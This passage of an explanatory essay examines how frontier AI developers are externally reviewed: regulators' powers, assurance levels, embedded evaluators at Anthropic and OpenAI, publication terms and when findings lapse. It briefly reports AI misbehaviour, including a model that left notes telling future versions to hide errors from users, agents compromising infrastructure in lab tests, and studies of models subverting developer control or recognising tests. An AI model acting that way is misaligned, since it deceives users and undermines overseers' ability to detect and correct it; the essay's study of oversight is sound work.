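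In California, the case depends almost entirely on the engineer's report. The attorney general could act on it with a subpoena and then a lawsuit, but SB 53 might not cover the statement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Helping an amateur break into one company would probably not qualify. The attorney general could instead use the Unfair Competition Law, as he did with OpenAI. Or, if the developer's published framework promised longer tests, he could argue that the company had falsely claimed to follow it.

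The UK's AI Security Institute could find the ability by letting M run for a day, if the developer submitted M and allowed enough time. The institute could then warn the developer, and its agreement with the developer might allow it to publish its findings. It could not demand the records of test B, so it might never learn whether the developer had concealed the problem or tested badly.

Suppose that nobody at the company had noticed the effect of the time limit. There would be no whistleblower and no revealing email, and California's exception for reasonable statements in good faith would probably protect the developer. Only someone who tested M again could discover the mistake. Testers in Brussels and London could both do that, but only those in Brussels could require a test and order the developer to act on the result. Unlike a fine, an order to reduce the risk would not require negligence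 or intent.

### State inspectors or licensed private reviewers

Supporters of licensed private review point to how fast AI is changing. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, argues that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules and then leave them unchanged. In his model, the government sets the outcome that developers must achieve, and private verifiers compete to develop better ways of measuring it. He also hopes to keep technical findings separate from political decisions. The American testing programme lends some support to this argument.

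In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares the proposal with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-certified agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were penalized only years later, and never enough to threaten their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete similarly on speed and cost. Buyers may not object, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

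The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent to careless verification when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a careless verifier approves five developers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of no disaster in five years is about 78%, so the verifier would most likely keep its licence and its reputation. If a disaster did happen, the government would revoke the licence only after the damage was done. A licensing authority therefore has to judge verifiers on something it can observe earlier, such as how many deliberately planted flaws they find or whether their results hold up when rechecked.

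Scholl also considers assigning verifiers at random, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. He objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat suggests he gives up on random assignment too soon. A public fund could likewise reward randomly assigned AI verifiers for results that others reproduce, at least for claims that someone can measure twice.

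Direct inspection avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own reviewer, and an official with legal powers can see records that a developer would never show to a contractor. But the state has to find people who understand frontier models and pay them enough to stay. Inspectors can also come under pressure from their own government or a foreign one. Soares reports that, after the EU announced a fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission may hesitate to order an American developer to withdraw a model, even if it has good evidence.

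A regulator can use both private reviewers and its own staff. Under the EU's regulation on evaluations, the Commission can appoint private experts, who work for the authority and not for the developer. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups also asked the EU to build up its own capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' self-declarations. The authority could check a sample of the safety case, as Britain's nuclear inspectors do. If competent private reviewers had already examined the whole case, a unit of 36 people could spend its time on the claims where a mistake would be most dangerous and on checking the reviewers.

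## Terms of engagement for AI reviewers: access, payment, publication and duration

A reviewer's access to a frontier AI developer still depends mostly on a contract, and even under EU law the developer hires its own evaluators. The contract determines how long the reviewers stay, what they may examine, who pays them and what they may publish. Because these terms vary, two reviews that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust.

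### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want every audit to state how much confidence it can support, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor depends on what the company provides at the lower levels, but takes less for granted and examines more of the company at the higher ones. The last column applies the levels to the chatbot M.

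| Level | How the auditor works | What could still be wrong after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at one system | The developer left out test C, or uses M without safeguards in its own research. |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The developer withheld or altered records, and the auditor had no means of noticing. |
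| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Several people at the developer worked together to deceive the auditor. |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody, including the auditor, has thought of the danger. |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know that the records are genuine and that no others exist. For M, that might mean accounting for everything the developer's computers ran during the test period, so that a hidden run of test C would leave an unexplained gap.

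Higher levels also take longer, because an auditor who no longer relies on the company's word has more records to read and more people to interview. Many reviewers get very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end received four days.

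Readers know this because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Going by the descriptions above, four days of testing can hardly support more than AAL-1. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff come closer to AAL-2, but only for the question of how fast AI was speeding up research.

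The proposal's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another AI testing organisation, and all three organisations would get more work if developers adopted it. But even a reader who discounts the authors' enthusiasm for audits can use the scale. When a developer advertises an "independent assessment", the reader can ask which level it reached and why.

### How a sound review of one model can mislead about the company

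Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", or drawing conclusions about a whole company after examining only one part of it. They argue that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and company decision-making interact. A model can cause harm even if it never reaches a customer.

Suppose M's developer uses its models in six settings: the public chatbot, a programming tool, three research projects and a platform where contractors rate answers. Each setting has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others, so the chance that at least one is flawed is about 26%. A perfect review of the public chatbot, followed by fixing any serious flaw it finds, lowers this only to about 23%. Anyone who treats that review as a verdict on the whole company will be far too confident, even though everything in the review is correct.

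The incidents of 2026 began in research tests and on contractor platforms, which a review of the released product could easily have left out. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the set-up used for ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A tester who saw only that set-up would have had little warning of what the same agents might do in the laboratory.

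A review can also cover one danger and leave out others. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5's ability to speed up AI research, and states in its summary that the assessment does not cover alignment. A customer who hears only that METR reviewed Opus 5.5 may assume that the review covered alignment too.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. A single audit may be narrower, as long as a company's audits together cover all four. But a broader audit leaves less time for each part. A team of six that stays for four months has 24 person-months, so if it divides them equally among six settings, each gets four. The team reviewing DeepMind's safety case spent about that long on one published argument, without running any tests.

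### Repeating the developer's tests, trying other methods or lending expertise

The reviewer's task matters as much as their access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, divides outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the reviewer checks the developer's own work. One way is to rerun test A with the same prompts and scoring. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such reruns often reveal mistakes in the original software or results that change when a prompt is slightly reworded. A rerun requires a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the procedure, which developers often find difficult to provide. Another way is to assess whether test A measures real skill at breaking into networks or only skill at puzzles. This assessment is most useful while the developer can still redesign the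 test.

Confirmation can also mean following the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. A reviewer may then notice, for example, that the developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

To check whether a safety finding is robust, the reviewer uses different methods from the developer's. A reviewer might set aside the developer's tests and spend a month trying to get the model to help with a real attack on a practice network. OpenAI describes its independent laboratory testing this way, with outside teams using their own methods to reach a claim about an ability. Such an assessment can find a danger that the developer's tests were not designed to detect. If it finds nothing, that does not establish that the developer reported its own results truthfully.

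In supplementation, the developer borrows expertise or staff it lacks, such as a biologist to design a test of laboratory skills. The Forum acknowledges that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. The biologist is closer to a temporary employee than to a reviewer, so the biologist's name in a safety case should not count as external review of that case.

The Forum's categories mainly concern a model and its safeguards. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Homewood and colleagues (2025), proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company that wants such a review has to settle six questions:

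1. Who conducts it?
2. Which sources of information can the reviewer use?
3. How does the reviewer judge compliance?
4. What does the public learn?
5. How do the findings affect development and release?
6. When does the review take place?

For each question, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer. They expect the reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect costs, possible leaks and damage to the company's reputation, but think practices from other industries can reduce these problems.

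Suppose M's developer has a framework that requires it to finish all tests for dangerous abilities before release and to run filters on all traffic. A compliance reviewer would compare the test dates with the release date, list every way people can access M, and ask for proof that the filters run on each one. A reviewer who did this at Anthropic might have noticed that the filters did not cover the contractors' platforms, which more thorough testing of the model would not have revealed.

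A compliance review checks a company against its own framework, so a company that promises little will pass easily, and one that revises its thresholds can keep complying while its models become more dangerous. Customers can learn from the result whether the company keeps its word, which is valuable when much of a safety case consists of promises about monitoring, alerts and pauses. Someone still has to review the safety case itself to find out whether those promises would be enough.

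### Anthropic's evaluators and the open letter

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer over a long period with access close to an employee's. Anthropic expects them to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about release, talk directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

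On 18 September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Many details, including how the evaluators will report, were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Faculty's tasks include testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment, but Anthropic has not said publicly how far Faculty could go beyond these tasks on its own initiative.

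Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the agreement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can add evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Anthropic is also discussing trials with METR and others, who would use their own money.

That same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives the signatories' minimum conditions:

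- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- No payment or other reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and its Claude practice would suffer if customers came to see Claude as dangerous. NPR notes that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this conflict.

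The earlier arithmetic on back-checks shows why the signatories object to side business. In that example, a reviewer who stood to gain 10 by suppressing a finding stayed honest if half of all reviews were back-checked. If reporting the finding would also lose the reviewer other business worth 10, the reviewer gains 20 by suppressing it, and every review needs a back-check. If the other business is worth more than 10, even back-checking every review isn't enough.

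A large firm also has more to lose. Accenture advises governments and companies in many industries, and a proven cover-up could cost it far more than its work with Anthropic is worth. That risk could outweigh the temptation to hide problems, but only if someone is likely to discover the cover-up. A report on confidential training data would be hard for outsiders to check unless another evaluator had the same access.

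An evaluator with a fixed fee could satisfy the condition on rewards and still expect, like an auditor under Gujarat's old rules, to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The condition will work only if "other reward" includes contract renewal.

### The White House accord

At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Among other steps, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, and no law prevents a signatory from choosing a lenient auditor, setting a narrow scope or ending the work. The wording NPR quotes does not cover payment or publication.

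The word "or" also allows very different kinds of checking. A company could satisfy the promise with an auditor who spends a year comparing its conduct with its framework, or perhaps with an evaluator who tests one safeguard for a week. In November OpenAI said its new agreements with assessors supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. If companies treat the accord as the standard, the public can hold them to less than it could two weeks before the signing.

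### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's November agreements are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity. The tasks and terms differ a good deal among the four.

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
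| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run at first, with a review of monitoring still to be agreed | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's systems | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

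By the Forum's categories, Transluce confirms OpenAI's work by reviewing its methods, while METR may choose its own searches and experiments within the selected run. Goodfire's role is closer to supplementation, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this role looks like contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. Readers could learn from Goodfire's publications but should not count it as a fourth independent judge.

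Payment is less clear than scope. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it gets some free computing power to use their models. It has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier terms gave outside testers money or subsidised computing, and payment never depended on the result. If the November agreements follow the same rule, they meet the wording of the letter's condition on rewards, but OpenAI still decides whether to renew them.

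Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. There is some basis for this concern, since GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

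Apollo receives code, data, records of training runs and access to intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can suggest others.

### What Apollo may publish

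Apollo's publication terms are better than a right to publish a report alone. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects those conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights. Readers who know that Apollo never saw the records of internal use will not mistake its silence on that subject for approval.

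Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

OpenAI's refusal to confirm a point is stronger evidence that the point is damaging if OpenAI rarely refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose 20% of the points Apollo asks about are damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of those. If it also refuses to confirm 5% of harmless points, a refusal raises the chance that a point is damaging from 20% to 80%. If it refuses to confirm 40% of harmless points, citing confidentiality, the chance rises only to 33%. A developer can therefore make its refusals uninformative by refusing often, unless the assessor also publishes how many requests it made.

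Under the terms METR accepted for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR had to approve the final text, according to Tom's Guide. Such an approval right prevents a developer from attributing statements to the reviewer that the reviewer hasn't accepted. Readers still can't tell what earlier drafts contained, so a reviewer who wants them to judge the developer's influence could publish a list of the changes.

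### Employee-like access and a narrowing scope

Many AI safety researchers consider the November agreements far weaker than what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

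Her point about messages is strong. An employee in an interview answers the questions the assessor thought of, but an assessor reading old messages can find what worried staff before they knew anyone would ask, as investigators of the 737 MAX did in Boeing's emails. Messages also contain trade secrets and private remarks, so a developer has fair reasons to restrict access. It could let assessors search the messages on its premises and require permission for any copying.

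Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams, and that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI confirmed the narrower scope in a footnote to its announcement.

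OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to talk to employees who are not on the list. These are reasonable points about a first attempt. thezvi finds the access "nothing like employee level" but still welcomes the agreements, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily. He also observes that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

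Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the assessment's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

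Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the contract. If Meinke is right, Apollo could answer at most part of its question about training and none of the other three. A final report that found no subversion would then support a much smaller claim than the November announcement suggested. The dispute also shows why Apollo's right to describe its limits matters. Without that right, the public might have learned of the narrower scope only from the report, or not at all.

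Press reports of these agreements describe access and publication but not who may end the work early. This omission matters less if the developer can reinterpret the scope, because it can then stop an awkward line of inquiry without ending the agreement. A reviewer would be better protected if the contract listed the systems, records and periods to be reviewed and sent disputes to someone neither side employs.

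### Three dismissals

Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Thezvi reports that all three were closely involved with that investigation.

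Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they saw its dealings with the assessors from the inside.

The dismissals may have been justified, but no outsider has enough evidence to judge. An employee who hands over material outside the agreed channels can endanger security even with good intentions, and a developer that tolerated this would have to trust every assessor with everything. Whatever the facts of these three cases, other employees will draw conclusions about the risk of talking to an assessor.

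Suppose five employees know of a problem that the safety case leaves out. If each has a 30% chance of telling an assessor, independently of the others, the assessor has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance to 10%, the assessor's chance falls to 41%. If, in addition, only one of the five is on the list of people approved to speak to the assessor, it falls to 10%. Reviewers' agreements could reduce this fear by stating what employees may share and promising that nobody will lose their job for sharing it. The developer could still punish real leaks, and employees would know in advance which disclosures are allowed.

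### When a review should expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change models and the software around them, and users change their behavior. They want each finding to come with its assumptions stated, and to lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds.

A new version of the model is the obvious reason for a review to lapse, but it isn't the only one. OpenAI explains that a model's performance on long tasks also depends on the environment and on what it calls the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of information and helps it recover from mistakes. A better harness can make M more capable without any further training. A reviewer of M could link each claim to the changes that would void it:

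| Change | Findings that should lapse | Findings that may stand |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains M further. | Tests of M's abilities and behaviour | How quickly staff respond to alerts |
| M gets new tools, a better harness or more time per task. | Tests of what M can do | What M's training rewarded |
| The developer alters a filter or opens a new route to M. | The share of harmful requests that M's safeguards block | Tests of M without safeguards |
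| M begins work in a hospital or in the developer's own research. | The list of possible harms | Results of the original tests, as a record of those settings |
| Someone finds that M recognises tests. | Any claim that M behaves well because it did so in tests | Evidence that M can do something dangerous |
| The company cuts its monitoring team or changes its framework. | The compliance review | Tests of M's abilities |
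| A serious incident goes unnoticed for months. | Any claim that staff would have noticed misbehaviour | Findings that do not depend on monitoring |

Linking each change to the claims it affects keeps small changes from voiding the entire review. Otherwise no review would last a week, and developers and readers would soon ignore the rule. Somebody still has to judge whether a change is large enough to matter. The developer sees each change first and benefits from calling it small, so the reviewer could decide instead, using a list of all changes from the developer.

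A fixed end date is also useful because some changes go unnoticed. Suppose there is a 15% chance each month of a change that invalidates an important finding. The chance that the review still holds is about 38% after six months and 14% after a year. At that rate, a yearly audit would be out of date for most of the year unless someone watched for changes between audits.

Brundage and colleagues would set the timing of reviews according to what is being reviewed. Matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, would get a thorough periodic review, with an extra one after a release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor settings that change every day. Embedded evaluators could do much of this if they stayed. A team that leaves after six weeks or four months can describe what it saw, but it won't know when its findings go out of date unless the developer is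 required to tell it.

### Paying, assigning and auditing the reviewers

Anthropic pays Accenture directly but believes that, in the long term, the money should come from a pool or from governments. A pool prevents a developer from rewarding a reviewer through the fee. However, the Gujarat experiment did not test a pool by itself, and a reviewer paid from a pool would still need the developer's cooperation to see the next model. METR's disclosure indicates that even an unpaid reviewer feels this dependence. A pool would therefore work better if the developer could not tighten access terms for a reviewer who annoyed it.

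Finding evaluators would be much harder than paying for them. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year. At a rough guess of $500,000 a year per evaluator, including computing, that would pay for 400 people. Andrew Freedman of Fathom says the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who helped devise Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the developers during their careers.

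Some safeguards would worsen the shortage of qualified reviewers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. A two-year wait would exclude many of the people who best understand how a frontier model is trained, and they might stay with the developers rather than wait. A shorter wait, together with a ban on reviewing one's former team, would keep more of them available.

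The shortage of reviewers and the need for secrecy also make random assignment difficult. A public fund could instead choose from a short list and let the developer reject one organisation if it gives its reasons in writing. The fund would keep those reasons, and would notice if a developer rejected the strictest reviewer every year.

Standard terms would be cheaper than any of these reforms and would need no additional experts. OpenAI now has different rules for each of four assessors. If every reviewer had the same minimum time, right to report what it could not examine, and protection for employees who talk to it, a developer could not make reviewers compete by accepting weaker terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Large buyers could also help. Brundage and colleagues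 suggest that governments require audits of the AI they purchase, especially for health and defence. A group of hospitals could refuse to install M without a review that meets the standard terms.

To check the reviewers, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the body that inspects the auditors of US-listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Reviews of frontier developers are few enough that a small staff could inspect most of them.

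The inspectors would have to see some of the same confidential evidence, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. Another solution is to have AI systems summarise what is too sensitive to share, but such summaries are risky at present, given the errors AI analysts made in the Hugging Face investigation.

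The new body would also compete with the review firms for experts, though it would need fewer than a second full review would, because inspecting a reviewer's notes takes less time than repeating the work. If its inspectors came from the same few organisations as the reviewers, they would probably share the reviewers' assumptions about which dangers matter. Some inspectors would therefore need to come from fields such as nuclear safety or financial auditing, where people know how to examine a colleague's judgement even when they could not have made it themselves.
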